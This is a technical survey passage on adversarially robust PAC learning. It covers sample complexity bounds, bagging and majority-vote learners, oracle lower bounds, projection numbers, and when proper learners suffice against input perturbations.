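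With d = 10, δ = 0.05, 13,000 examples and the constants set to 1, the excess over R* is about 0.001 if R* is 0, about 0.004 if R* is 0.01, and about 0.017 if R* is 0.25. Montasser's bound from the reduction is about 0.26 in all three cases because of its log² n factor.

### Worst-case cost and the cost of a particular problem

Any class with finite VC dimension can thus be learned robustly with the same number of examples as ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. The result of Schmidt and colleagues on two Gaussian clouds is consistent with this, because it is about particular distributions on which ordinary learning is unusually easy. For half-spaces, a guarantee that covers every distribution needs a number of examples proportional to the dimension of the space, in both ordinary and robust learning.

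The bounds also settle a conjecture about individual problems. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, looked for a quantity that determines how many examples a learner needs for a particular class and adversary. They considered lists of n examples that some hypothesis fits robustly. Suppose a learner sees all but one example of such a list and must label a point z chosen by the adversary. Sometimes z could be a perturbation of either a positive or a negative missing example, and either one would complete a list that some hypothesis fits robustly. The learner can give z only one label, so it makes a mistake on one of the two lists.

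Their measure is the largest n for which a learner makes at least n/3 left-out mistakes on some list, however it settles these conflicts. The precise definition requires a finite set of lists on which this happens. They proved that a class is robustly learnable exactly when this number is finite, and that in the realizable setting the sample size is this number divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors. They also conjectured that the number is at most of order d.

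Montasser proved this conjecture in the 2026 paper using the left-out bound for bootstrap samples. Binomial bagging gives an explicit bound. If the learner settles every conflict using the vote trained on the other n − 1 examples, it makes at most 60d left-out mistakes on any list. So n/3 is at most 60d, and the measure is at most 180d.

But a bound based on d can far exceed the number of examples a particular problem needs. In one example from the 2022 paper, the class contains every possible classifier, so its VC dimension is infinite, and the adversary can replace any input with any other. Only the two constant classifiers can then be robustly correct on anything, and in the realizable setting the learner needs just one example to choose between them. In a less extreme case, the class consists of half-spaces over infinitely many features, and the adversary can change all but k of the features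 arbitrarily. The learner can ignore the corrupted features and learn from about k examples.

Bagging can fail on such problems. Its RERMs use the perturbation sets of their training examples, but bagging never uses the perturbation sets of other inputs. In 2022, Montasser and colleagues called such learners *local* and constructed a problem on which they all fail. The problem has infinitely many triples of points. Every hypothesis labels the first point of each triple +1 and the second −1, and every possible labeling of the third points is given by some hypothesis. In each triple, the adversary can move either the first point or the second onto the third, but not both.

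A learner that knows the perturbation sets of all inputs can look up which of the first two points in a triple can reach the third and label the third accordingly, without any training data. A local learner has to guess in every triple that its sample misses, and for any sample size, some perturbation map gives it an expected robust risk of at least 1/6. The class has infinite VC dimension, so the guarantees for bagging don't apply to it.

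The 2022 measure gives the right sample size for any such pair of class and adversary, up to logarithmic factors, but it is hard to work with because it involves every possible way of settling the conflicts. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that a simpler number could replace it, the largest n for which there is a finite collection of lists of n examples where every example in every list conflicts with another list in the collection. If the adversary can't move anything, this number equals the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri list this conjecture as an open problem.

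## How many hypotheses must be combined

Learners can be improper to different degrees. A proper learner outputs one hypothesis from the class. An improper learner may take a vote over three hypotheses, a hundred, or 2^n, as binomial bagging does. Some go further and output a predictor that is not a vote at all.

For the class H on which every proper learner fails, a vote of three is enough. Suppose the data come from some D_T. Split the n examples into three equal blocks and run RERM on each. We already know that their vote has robust risk 0 if the three hypotheses are all different. If two of them are the same hypothesis h, the vote can fail only where h does, but h has then fitted two independent blocks. If h has robust risk above ε, it fits a second block robustly with probability below (1 − ε)^(n/3). There are three pairs of blocks, so the vote's robust risk exceeds ε with probability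 at most

3·(1 − ε)^(n/3)

For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, 117 examples are enough for every D_T in every group, but no fixed number of examples is enough for a proper learner on all of them.

### Three votes in ordinary learning

In ordinary learning, three votes are enough for every class. The learner splits its sample into three equal blocks, runs ERM on each and takes the majority vote. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, proved that the expected risk of this vote is of order d/n, which a single ERM can't achieve in general. They conjectured that the rule is also optimal with high probability. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most

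10⁷ · (d + log(1/δ))/n

The bound has the optimal order of growth, but its constant is far too large for planning sample sizes. With d = 10, a risk of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound gives about 1.3 billion examples, whereas the formula of Blumer and colleagues gives about 5,600 with a single ERM.

The vote errs at a point x only if at least two of the three hypotheses err there. Suppose an ERM errs with probability 5% on 10% of inputs and never errs elsewhere. One ERM then has an average risk of 0.5%. Two independent ERMs both err on an average of 0.025% of inputs, and since there are three pairs, the vote errs on at most 0.075% on average. In general, the average probability that two independent ERMs both err is at most of order d/n. Montasser used this bound on squared error probabilities to analyse bagging.

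The argument carries over to an adversary that must choose one perturbation of each input before the learner sees any data. A real adversary can inspect the three hypotheses first and search U(x) for a point where two of them err. For H, it can find one only if two of the hypotheses are the same. In a class where every pair of hypotheses erred together at some point in nearly every U(x), a majority vote of three would fail on nearly every example.

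### Why order d* voters are enough

The full bagged vote is accurate, but it covers far too many subsamples to compute. A learner has to draw some voters at random, so the question is how many it needs for the sampled vote to be as accurate as the full one.

For a single point, the number of hypotheses needed is small. If more than three quarters of the full vote is right at a point z, and N voters are drawn from it independently, the chance that at least half of them are wrong at z is at most e^(−N/8). With 40 voters this is below 1%, whatever the hypothesis class.

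The adversary chooses z after the learner has drawn its voters, so the sampled vote must be right at every point of U(x). If U(x) has at most k points, the chance that a vote of N voters fails at any of them is at most k·e^(−N/8). With k = 1,000 and N = 100, that is below 0.4%. On the order of log k voters are therefore enough, regardless of the hypothesis class.

When U(x) is infinite, this count gives no useful bound, but the dual VC dimension d* does, as it did when the 2019 learner reduced its number of voters. A point z affects the vote only through the labels the voters give it. N voters could label a point in 2^N ways, but at most about (eN/d*)^d* of these patterns can occur. The standard proof of uniform convergence then applies with the voters as the random sample, the points in place of the classifiers and d* in place of d, so an N proportional to d* is enough.

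Montasser's algorithm samples voters from the full vote and makes on the order of d* + log(1/δ) RERM calls. For all but a small fraction of examples, more than three quarters of the full vote is correct at each perturbation, and more than five eighths of the sampled voters are then correct at each perturbation too. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that sampling also works for binomial bagging, with on the order of d* + log(n/δ) calls for each prefix of the sample. In the agnostic setting, Montasser's reduction needs on the order of d*·(log n + log(1/δ)) calls.

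Bagging calls RERM only for the voters it uses, whereas the 2019 learner made about n^d calls to find a vote of similar size. Bagging's calls are independent, so they can run in parallel, while boosting must finish each round before starting the next. Bagging therefore learns a class robustly in reasonable time if the class has a fast RERM algorithm and a moderate d*.

### A class in which large groups err together

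Since d* can be exponential in d, the number of calls can be too. Montasser proved that this is unavoidable for some classes. In his model, the learner can access the class only through an RERM *oracle*, a black box that runs RERM on any data set it is given. The learner may choose the data sets, evaluate the returned hypotheses at any point and combine them in any way.

For every d and every sample size m, Montasser's theorem gives a set of inputs, a perturbation map and a finite collection of classes, each with VC dimension d and dual dimension d* = 2^(d+1) − 1. Every learner that makes at most d* − 1 calls has a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 for some class in the collection and some robustly realizable distribution. As in the theorem about proper learners, the sample size is fixed first and the class may depend on it.

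The construction makes every small group of hypotheses share an error. It uses a large number K of hypotheses f_1, ..., f_K and sets B = 2^d − 1. For each label b and each set J of at most B hypotheses, there is a point (b, J) that the hypotheses in J label −b and all the others label b.

On these points, any 2B + 1 hypotheses can produce every label pattern, because the less common label in a pattern appears at most B times, and some point has as its J exactly the hypotheses that give that label. No point splits 2B + 2 hypotheses evenly, so the dual VC dimension d* is 2B + 1. Shattering d + 1 points would take 2^(d+1) = 2B + 2 hypotheses, and each point would have to split them evenly, which is impossible. The VC dimension is therefore at most d. It is also at least d, because B is large enough for the hypotheses to shatter d points.

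Each distribution has a target hypothesis f_t. To produce an example, it draws a label Y and a random set A of hypotheses. A never contains the target, and it contains each other hypothesis with probability 1 − 1/(1000·d*). The example's perturbation set consists of all points (Y, J) with J inside A. A hypothesis makes a robust mistake exactly when it belongs to A, so the target has robust risk 0 and every other hypothesis makes a robust mistake on more than 99.9% of examples.

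If a vote has 2B voters, all in A, the adversary can choose a J that contains half of them and produce a tie. With 2B + 1 different voters, at most B can be wrong at any of these points, so the vote has robust risk 0. The smallest vote that is sure to work therefore has exactly d* members.

| VC dimension d | Largest group with a common error | Different voters that guarantee a robust vote | ERM calls in ordinary learning |
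| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 31 | 63 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2,047 | 3 |

For d = 10, a robust learner that makes 2,046 calls can fail no matter how many examples it has, while in ordinary learning three calls are enough for any class of that dimension.

### Why no other combination helps

Instead of taking a plain vote, a learner might find the target itself or work out each point's correct label from the labels that a few hypotheses give. The rest of Montasser's construction rules out both.

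The learner can't tell which hypothesis is the target because many others also fit the training data robustly. A hypothesis fits robustly if none of the m random sets A contains it. This is very unlikely for any one hypothesis, but K is so large that many fit anyway. For d = 1 and a single training example, K is 9 million, and about 3,000 hypotheses fit. Each further example multiplies K by 3,000, so the expected number that fit stays the same. Given the data, each of these is equally likely to be the target, and the learner finds it in two calls with probability below 1/1,000.

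Random shuffling hides the labels. The set of inputs contains many copies, or *blocks*, of the points (b, J), and in each block a separate random permutation determines which input represents which point. The learner knows the perturbation map but not the permutations, so it can't infer anything about b or J from an input's name.

With d = 1, suppose the two calls return f_1 and f_2. Consider the points (+1, {1}) and (−1, {2}).

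| Point | f_1 | f_2 | Every other hypothesis, including the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (+1, {1}) | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| (−1, {2}) | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The returned hypotheses give the two points identical labels, so the learner can't use them to tell the points apart. A third hypothesis labels the points differently and would let the learner distinguish them. For general d, the proof splits the returned hypotheses into two groups of at most B each, and uses one group as the J of a point with b = +1 and the other as the J of a point with b = −1. With d* returned hypotheses, one group would have more than B members, and no point has a J that large.

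On a new example, the first point is almost always an allowed perturbation if Y = +1, and the second point almost always is if Y = −1. If the learner's predictor gives both points the same label, it fails for one of the two values of Y. If it gives them different labels, it is right for both values or wrong for both, depending on the hidden permutation. In each case it fails with probability 1/2.

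Training examples reveal something about the blocks they come from, but there are so many blocks that a new example almost never falls in one of these. The oracle's choice among tied hypotheses might also reveal information about the permutations. For d = 1 and one training example, two returned hypotheses out of 9 million can carry about 46 bits of information, but the construction has about 16 million blocks, so they reveal almost nothing about a typical block. Averaged over the random choices, the robust risk is above 0.49, which proves the theorem.

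### What the lower bound doesn't rule out

The theorem concerns the number of oracle calls, and it doesn't imply that every good predictor is complicated. In each of these problems, the target is a single hypothesis in the class, and it has robust risk 0. The rule that labels (b, J) with b has robust risk 0 on all the distributions. A learner that knew the permutations could output this rule without any data or oracle calls.

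The theorem does not make large votes necessary for every class, either. For half-spaces through the origin in ten dimensions, d* is 10, so bagging needs a constant times 10 calls, plus a term for the confidence. The theorem also relies on very large perturbation sets. If U(x) has at most k points, order log k voters are enough even when d* is enormous.

### Starting from an ordinary learner

An RERM oracle is a strong tool because it solves the robust problem on any sample. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) gives a method that needs only an ordinary learner for the class, with no robustness guarantee.

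The method has two layers. The inner layer takes a small subset of the training examples and lists all their perturbations with the correct labels. It boosts the ordinary learner on this list until the resulting vote is right on every entry, then reduces the vote to on the order of d* hypotheses. This smaller vote fits the subset robustly, as an RERM would, but is not a member of the class. The outer layer follows the 2019 approach with these votes in place of RERMs, so its output is a vote over votes.

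If each perturbation set has at most k points, the method calls the ordinary learner on the order of (log m + log k)² + log(1/δ) times for m training examples. The number of examples it needs depends on d and the square of d*, but not on k, where d and d* are the VC dimension and dual VC dimension of the set of classifiers the ordinary learner can return.

Some dependence on k is unavoidable. Montasser and colleagues proved that for some perturbation map, every such method needs at least

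log k / log(2/ε)

calls on some problem, unless the training sample is larger than k⁹/8. This holds even if the ordinary learner only returns hypotheses from a class of VC dimension 1, where d* is at most 3. In their proof, each successive hypothesis may leave a fraction ε/2 of the previous one's mistakes in every perturbation set. After T calls, about k·(ε/2)^T mistakes remain, and the adversary needs only one. With k = 2^20 and ε = 0.1 this gives at least five calls. With as many perturbations as in the 32-by-32 image example, it gives about 2,900.

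An RERM oracle avoids this problem because it accounts for all perturbations of its training examples at once, but it may be computationally hard to implement. Bubeck and colleagues showed in 2019 that, under plausible assumptions, some problems are easy to learn in the ordinary sense but computationally intractable to learn robustly.

The two-layer method also has to list the perturbations, or at least sample from them under changing weights. In other settings, such as adversarial training, the learner has only an attack procedure, which takes a classifier and an example and returns one misclassified perturbation if there is any. Montasser and colleagues proved that an ordinary ERM may then need about k attacks. The dependence on k disappears if the class has an *online* learner, one that updates after each mistake and makes at most M mistakes on any sequence of examples that some member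 of the class labels correctly. Training it on the perturbations that the attack finds takes at most 2(M/ε)·log(M/δ) examples and at most that many attacks.

### A predictor that is not a vote

The most general improper learners don't have to build their output from members of the class. In 2022, Montasser and colleagues described such a learner that is optimal, up to constant factors, for each pair of hypothesis class and perturbation map. It extends the *one-inclusion graph*, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced for ordinary learning in 1994.

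In the ordinary version, the learner takes the n − 1 training inputs and the test input. The graph has a vertex for each way the class can label these n points, and an edge between any two labellings that differ at exactly one point. Haussler and colleagues showed that the edges can be directed so that at most d leave each vertex. If two labellings agree with the training labels, the learner predicts using the one that the edge between them points to. Its expected risk is then at most d/n.

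An adversary breaks this method in two ways. The test point z is no longer a random draw like the training points, so the averaging behind the d/n bound fails. Each z in U(x) also leads to a different graph, and the predictions from these graphs may disagree.

The 2022 learner uses one graph for all test points. Its vertices are all the lists of n labelled examples that some member of the class fits robustly. An edge joins two lists that differ in one example, where the two differing examples have opposite labels and a common perturbation z. The 2022 measure of sample size uses these same conflicts.

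For thresholds with r = 1, the list (2, −1), (5, −1) and the list (2, −1), (6.5, +1) are both vertices, because thresholds above 6 robustly fit the first and thresholds above 3 and up to 5.5 robustly fit the second. The adversary can move both 5 and 6.5 to 5.8, so an edge joins the two lists for z = 5.8. If the learner has seen only (2, −1) and must label 5.8, it predicts −1 if the edge points to the first list and +1 if it points to the second.

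When several missing examples could have led to z, the learner outputs a label if some completed list with that label receives the edges from all completed lists with the other label. At most one label can meet this condition. If each example in a list is left out in turn, the learner makes at most as many mistakes as the list has examples with an outgoing edge. The learner chooses edge directions that minimize the largest number of such examples in any list.

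To show that this is optimal, Montasser and colleagues use any competing learner to choose directions for the edges. They take a list of 2n examples, train the competitor on n random draws from it, and find the chance that it fails on a given example when the draws miss that example. If this chance is below 1/2, they direct that example's edges towards the list. These choices can't conflict. When the draws miss the one example in which two joined lists differ, the competitor's training data have the same distribution for both lists, and its label for z is right for only one of them, so the chance of failure can't be below 1/2 for both.

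Any accurate learner gives a way to direct the graph's edges so that few leave each vertex, and the best way of directing them does at least as well. With 2n − 1 examples, the graph learner's worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times that of any learner with n examples. The graph learner must know the hypothesis class and the perturbation map in full, and the graph may be infinite, so this result doesn't give a practical algorithm.

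The graph learner also succeeds on the problem with infinitely many triples of points, where the graph has no edges because the perturbation map already determines every label. Local learners such as bagging, which see only the perturbation sets of their training examples, fail on this problem however many hypotheses they combine, because combining hypotheses doesn't supply the missing information about the adversary. Adversarial training is local in the same sense. Montasser and colleagues give randomized smoothing as a practical method that is not local, because it uses the test input's perturbation set when predicting.

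## When a learner can stay inside the class

Evaluating a vote of d* hypotheses takes d* times as much work as evaluating one, and nobody can run the graph learner on a realistic problem. Using a single hypothesis from the class saves computation wherever one is good enough. The impossibility theorem covers one specially built class, and proper learning works under several conditions on the class, the adversary or the goal.

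### Linear predictors

RERM learns a class whenever its robust loss class has finite VC dimension. For half-spaces in n dimensions, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) proved in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* that the robust loss class has VC dimension exactly n + 1, the same as the half-spaces themselves. Their adversary can add to any input any vector from a fixed set that is closed, bounded, convex and symmetric around zero, as all the usual norm balls are.

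A half-space classifier has a weight vector a and an offset b, and it predicts the sign of a·x − b. On an example (x, y), the adversary tries to push the margin y(a·x − b) below zero. The most it can subtract is the largest value of a·v over all v in B, which is the same for every x. Multiplying a and b by a positive number doesn't change the classifier, so we can scale them so that this value is 1. The classifier is then robustly correct on (x, y) exactly when the margin is above 1.

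The margins on a list of examples are linear functions of a and b, which together have n + 1 coordinates. With n + 2 examples, the margins therefore satisfy a linear equation that is the same for all classifiers, and this equation rules out some pattern of robust mistakes. For examples on the line at 2, 6 and 10, all with label +1, the margin at 6 is always the average of the margins at 2 and 10. If both of those are above 1, so is the margin at 6, so no classifier makes a robust mistake only at 6.

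For linear classifiers on the 32-by-32 colour images with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, the general bound for finite perturbation sets, of order d·log k, is about 39 million. The true VC dimension of the loss class is 3,073.

The loss class can even be simpler than the hypothesis class. Cullina and colleagues showed that the loss class's VC dimension falls by one for each independent direction in which the adversary can move inputs without limit. If the adversary can change all but k features arbitrarily, the VC dimension is k + 1, however many features there are.

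A norm ball doesn't have this effect on every class. Suppose the inputs are the points of an n-dimensional integer grid and the class consists of *singletons*, hypotheses that label one point +1 and all others −1. This class has VC dimension 1. The adversary may change each coordinate by at most 1. In the plane, take (−1, 1) and (1, −1) as examples with label −1. The adversary can move both examples to (0, 0), neither to (1, 1), and exactly one to each of (0, 1) and (1, 0). The singletons at these four points therefore produce every pattern of robust loss on the two examples, so the robust losses shatter them. In n dimensions, the same construction gives n shattered examples.

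Linear predictors also lose their advantage if the allowed perturbations can differ from input to input. Take N examples with label +1, and place 2^N points on a circle, one for each subset of the examples. Let the perturbation set U(x) consist of the points whose subset contains x. A half-plane can label any one of these points −1 and the rest +1, so it makes robust mistakes on exactly the examples in that point's subset. The robust loss class therefore shatters all N examples, although half-planes have VC dimension 3.

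Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) can fail here. Suppose D is uniform over N = 2m examples and the learner sees m of them. RERM may return the half-plane that cuts off the point corresponding to the set of unseen examples. This half-plane has robust risk at least 1/2, while a half-plane containing the whole circle has robust risk 0. Half-planes still have a proper robust learner against any adversary, but it has to do more than run RERM once.

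### Projecting a vote back into the class

The proper learner takes a vote and then looks for a member of the class that resembles it. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, defined a number that measures how well a class allows this. The *projection number* k_p is the smallest k of at least 2 with the following property:

For every finite list of members of the class, with repetitions allowed, some member of the class agrees with the list's majority vote at every point where fewer than 1/k of the list's entries disagree with that vote.

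For thresholds k_p is 2, the smallest possible value, because the majority vote of thresholds is itself a threshold.

For intervals, including the empty one, k_p is 3. The vote of the intervals from 0 to 4, 0 to 1 and 3 to 4 is positive on two separate stretches, so no interval matches it everywhere. But an interval only has to match the vote where fewer than a third of the voters dissent, and exactly a third dissent everywhere between 0 and 4. In general, if more than two thirds of the voters label a point p positive and more than two thirds label q positive, then more than a third label both positive, along with everything in between. Any negative vote between p and q therefore has more than a third of the voters dissenting, so one interval can match the vote wherever fewer than a third dissent.

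Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that in the realizable setting, a proper learner succeeds against every perturbation map with a number of examples of order

(k_p·d·log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε

The 2020 bound, which covered only ordinary learning, had a factor of k_p² on both terms.

The learner runs binomial bagging and then outputs a member h of the class that agrees with the vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k_p of the hypotheses disagree with the vote. Suppose the h learned without example i makes a robust mistake at some z in U(x_i). Then at least a fraction 1/k_p of the hypotheses trained without example i err at z. If fewer did, the vote would be right at z, and h would agree with it.

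The counting argument for binomial bagging needs only some fixed fraction of hypotheses to err at the same point, so it works with 1/k_p in place of one half. If w is the number of left-out mistakes and exceeds d, it gives

2^(w/(4k_p)) ≤ 4k_p·(ew/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially in w, so w is at most of order k_p·d·log k_p. For half-planes, with d = 3 and k_p = 4, w is at most 485, while the limit for the plain vote is 180. Guaranteeing an expected robust risk of 0.1 takes about 4,900 examples with this bound and 1,800 with the bound for the vote.

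The improper learner gets its high-probability guarantee from a further vote. The proper learner can't use one, because the vote would again produce a predictor outside the class, so it draws about log(1/δ) of the projected hypotheses at random and returns the one with the fewest robust mistakes on held-out examples.

The factor k_p·log k_p is large in high dimensions. Half-spaces in 3,072 dimensions have k_p = 3,074, so the bound is about 25,000 times the improper one, before constants. It is unclear how much of this factor is necessary. In ordinary learning, Bousquet and colleagues found classes on which every proper learner needs more examples by a factor of about log(k_p/d), up to a limit of log(1/ε). But they also proved that the support vector machine, a proper learner that picks the half-space with the widest gap between the two labels, avoids this extra factor.

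### Which classes have a finite projection number

Many classes have a finite projection number because, for some fixed k, any set of labelled points that no member fits contains k points that no member fits. Suppose we keep only the points where fewer than 1/k of the voters dissent, and label each by the vote. Given any k of these points, fewer than 1/k of the voters err on each one, so at least one voter fits all k. Every k of the points can therefore be fit by a member, so some member fits all of them, and the projection number is at most k.

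For half-spaces in n dimensions and finite sets of points, k = n + 2 works. In the plane, for example, if no line separates the positive points from the negative ones, then there are four of them that no line separates. Bousquet and colleagues give n + 2 as the projection number of half-spaces. They also show that the projection number is at most d + 1 for every class that is *intersection-closed* and *closed*. A class is intersection-closed if the region where several members are all positive is also the positive region of a member, as with axis-parallel rectangles. It is closed if every labelled set that no member fits has a finite subset that no member fits.

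Singletons on the natural numbers have an infinite projection number. For any k, among k + 1 different singletons, at most one labels a given point +1. That is less than a 1/k fraction of them, so a member of the class that matches the majority would have to label every point −1, and no singleton does. Adding the all-negative rule to the class lowers the projection number to 2.

The class H, on which every proper learner fails, has the same gap. For any k, choose a group X_m whose class H_m has at least k + 1 members, and let k + 1 of them vote. They all label the centres of X_m +1 and the centres of the other groups −1. At each private point, at most one of them dissents from the label +1. Fewer than 1/k of the voters therefore dissent at any point, so a matching member of H would have to agree with the vote everywhere. But members of H_m label their own private points −1, and members of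 other groups label the centres of X_m −1, so no member of H matches the vote, however large k is.

In ordinary learning, every class of finite VC dimension has a proper learner, and the projection number mainly affects whether that learner can avoid an extra factor of log(1/ε) in its sample complexity. In robust learning, the projection number can determine whether a proper learner exists at all.

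### Averages of real-valued predictors

When predictors output numbers, a learner can stay inside the class by averaging them instead of taking a vote. Attias and Hanneke (2024), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, studied functions with values between 0 and 1, where the loss on (x, y) is the largest value of |h(z) − y|^p over all z in U(x), for a fixed p of at least 1. They proved that a *convex* class, one that contains every weighted average of its members, has a proper robust learner if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. Linear functions form a convex class, since averaging two of them averages their weights.

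The *fat-shattering dimension* at scale γ is a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. It is the largest number of points that can be given reference levels so that, for every choice of "above" or "below" at each point, some function in the class is on the chosen side of every level by at least γ.

The learner builds a collection of members of the class, as the 2019 compression learner does, and predicts with their average. Since p is at least 1, the average's loss at a perturbed point is at most the average of the members' losses there. A few members that predict badly at a point therefore raise the loss there only a little, even if different members do badly at different points. The 2019 boosting step had to change because a real-valued function can spread a small error evenly over all examples, so reweighting them has no effect. To fix this, Attias and Hanneke give each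 training example its own error limit.

The proper learner needs more data here too. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner that averages needs fat³·fat*/ε⁵ samples and a second learner, which predicts with the median, needs only fat·fat*/ε². Here fat is the fat-shattering dimension at scale ε/p and fat* is its dual. For ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁵ is 100,000 and 1/ε² is 100. The second learner is improper because the median of several members of a convex class need not belong to the class.

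This result doesn't help with classifiers, because the average of two different classifiers takes the value 1/2 somewhere and so is not a classifier. If the labels in H are written as 1 and 0, the average of K different members of H_m equals 1 at the group's centres and 1 − 1/K at their private points, so its error on any example from D_T is at most 1/K. Each member has an error of 1 at each of its vulnerable centres. The average is a good predictor, but H doesn't contain it, so H is not convex and needs an improper learner. Rounding the average to 0 or 1 gives the majority vote.

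### Robustness to most perturbations

Some weaker goals also make proper learning possible. Under probabilistic robustness, where a hypothesis fails on an example only if it errs on more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations, a proper learner can still fail. Raman and colleagues show that it succeeds if its competitor in the class has to meet a slightly stricter limit ρ* < ρ. For every class of finite VC dimension, the sample size is of order

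( d/(ρ − ρ*)² · log(1/((ρ − ρ*)·ε)) + log(1/δ) ) / ε²

With ρ = 0.1 and ρ* = 0.05, the gap multiplies the term with d by 400, apart from the logarithm.

Let s be the share of an example's perturbations on which a hypothesis errs. The learner returns the hypothesis in the class for which s exceeds the stricter limit ρ* on the fewest training examples. The learner's loss jumps from 0 to 1 at s = ρ, and the competitor's at s = ρ*. The proof uses a third loss that is 0 up to ρ*, then rises linearly to 1 at ρ, so it is never below the learner's loss and never above the competitor's.

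This ramp has uniform convergence. The share s is an average of ordinary errors, one for each perturbation, and ordinary errors converge uniformly because d is finite. The slope 1/(ρ − ρ*) magnifies deviations only by a fixed factor. The learner's true risk is therefore at most its true ramp loss, which is close to its ramp loss on the sample. That sample loss is at most the stricter loss that the learner minimized. This minimum is at most the best competitor's stricter loss on the sample, which is close to the competitor's true risk.

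The class on which proper learners fail under a single cutoff is no longer an obstacle when the competitor is judged by a stricter cutoff than the learner. Every hypothesis in that class errs on at least a fraction ρ of the ball around each centre, so under a cutoff below ρ every hypothesis fails at every centre. The competitor's loss is then 1, and any predictor the learner outputs does at least as well.

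If the competitor must withstand every perturbation, plain RERM is enough, and the learner doesn't need to know how the perturbations are distributed. More data then allows a smaller ρ. With d = 10, ε = 0.1 and a million examples, ρ is about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner and its competitor can also be judged by the same loss, as long as that loss has no jump. Raman and colleagues prove that minimizing the average of min(s/ρ, 1) on the sample works for every class of finite VC dimension.

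### Tolerance for a slightly larger radius

In tolerant learning, the classifier must withstand perturbations of size r, while the hypothesis it is compared with must withstand perturbations of size (1 + γ)r. Fully proper learners can still fail in this setting, and a construction by Ashtiani and colleagues shows that the failure has little to do with the radius. They replace each private point near a centre x with an infinite sequence of private points, x + r/q, x + r/q², x + r/q³, …, where q is a prime number assigned to only one hypothesis, so that the sequences of different hypotheses don't overlap. Every ball around x contains points of the sequence, so a hypothesis that is vulnerable at x stays vulnerable at any smaller radius.

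In the tolerant setting, RERM followed by a smoothing step learns every class of finite VC dimension. Ashtiani and colleagues run RERM with the larger radius to get a member h of the class, then smooth it by giving each point z the label that h gives to the majority of the ball of radius γr around z. They call such learners "almost proper" because the output is a smoothed copy of a single member.

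Suppose the smoothed classifier errs at some z within distance r of x. Then h errs on at least half of the ball of radius γr around z, which lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x. In n dimensions, the smaller ball fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^n of the larger one. In two dimensions with γ = 0.5, this fraction is 1/9, so h errs on at least 1/18 of the larger ball.

Errors that fill a fixed share of a ball are easy to detect. By ordinary VC theory, each larger ball contains a finite set of points, on the order of d times the inverse of that share, that includes at least one error of every such h. The adversary might as well have only these points, and the bound on the loss class for finite perturbation sets applies. The learner never has to find them, since they appear only in the proof. In the realizable setting the sample size is, up to logarithmic factors,

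(d·(log d + n·log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε

A variant works in the agnostic setting too. It runs RERM on the points of a fine grid and gives every other point the label of its nearest grid point.

Smoothing any member of H produces the missing rule, which labels every point +1. This is because each member labels only countably many points −1, and these have zero volume in any ball.

As of 2026, tolerance no longer reduces the number of examples needed, because bagging needs on the order of d/ε examples with no tolerance and no factor of n. But the smoothing learner calls RERM only once, while bagging may have to call it on the order of d* times.

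The smoothing step is unnecessary if a class has no isolated errors. Raman and colleagues prove that plain RERM is a proper tolerant learner if every perturbation the learner must withstand lies in a small ball of allowed perturbations that the hypothesis labels identically. Half-spaces meet this condition when the perturbation sets are norm balls.

### Is any condition both necessary and sufficient?

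Proper learning is possible whenever the loss class has finite VC dimension, but this condition is not necessary. The class on the unit square has a loss class of infinite VC dimension, yet a learner that always returns the rule g succeeds.

Proper learning against a particular adversary doesn't require a finite projection number either. If H also includes the rule that labels everything +1, a proper learner can always return that rule. The projection number stays infinite, because a vote of members of H_m labels the centres of other groups −1, which the constant rule doesn't match. The projection number depends only on the class, so it is the same whether or not the adversary is harmless.

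The condition is much closer to exact if the learner must succeed against every adversary. Take the singletons on the natural numbers, and divide the inputs into groups, with one group of size 3m for each m. For every m, assign each number t a set of m inputs from that group, so that every possible set is assigned to some t. Let U(x) contain all the numbers t whose sets include x. On examples with label −1, each singleton is then vulnerable at exactly m inputs of each group, just like the members of H_m. The averaging argument therefore applies, and every proper learner fails, although the class has VC dimension 1 and is easy to learn without an adversary.

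The same argument applies to every closed class with an infinite projection number. Bousquet and colleagues show that such a class has arbitrarily large finite sets of labelled points that no member fits, but for each point in the set, some member errs only there. The argument uses these members in place of the singletons. If the set includes both labels, each input in a group is replaced by two inputs, one for each label. So in the realizable setting, a closed class of finite VC dimension has a proper learner against every adversary exactly when its projection number is finite.

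None of these results gives an exact condition for proper learning of a given class against a given adversary. The 2022 measure based on left-out mistakes gives an exact condition for improper learning, but it doesn't account for whether the learner's output lies in the class. An exact condition for proper learning would have to depend on the adversary as well as the class, because proper learners can learn the singletons against some adversaries but not others.

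## Whether neural network classes need improper learners

Montasser and colleagues left open in 2019 whether neural network classes of practical interest have a gap between proper and improper robust learning. One such class is all the functions that a single architecture can represent, perhaps with a limit on the size of the weights. The gap can be *infinite*, as it is for the class H, where an improper learner succeeds but no sample size is enough for a proper one. It can also be *quantitative*, meaning that both kinds of learner succeed but the proper one needs far more examples. A fixed architecture with ordinary perturbation sets can't have an infinite gap. It can have a large quantitative gap, although the example below is an artificial network.

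### Ruling out an infinite gap

An architecture fixes the inputs, the units and the connections between them. Each setting of the weights w gives one hypothesis, which labels an input z as +1 if the network's output f_w(z) is positive. RERM learns the class of these hypotheses if its robust loss class has finite VC dimension.

Thresholds show how the argument works. The threshold h_a makes a robust mistake on the example (x, +1) exactly when

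there is a real number z with x − r ≤ z ≤ x + r and z < a

This is equivalent to x − r < a, which doesn't contain z. The adversary's choice of z adds a "there is" to the condition for a mistake, and here we can remove it.

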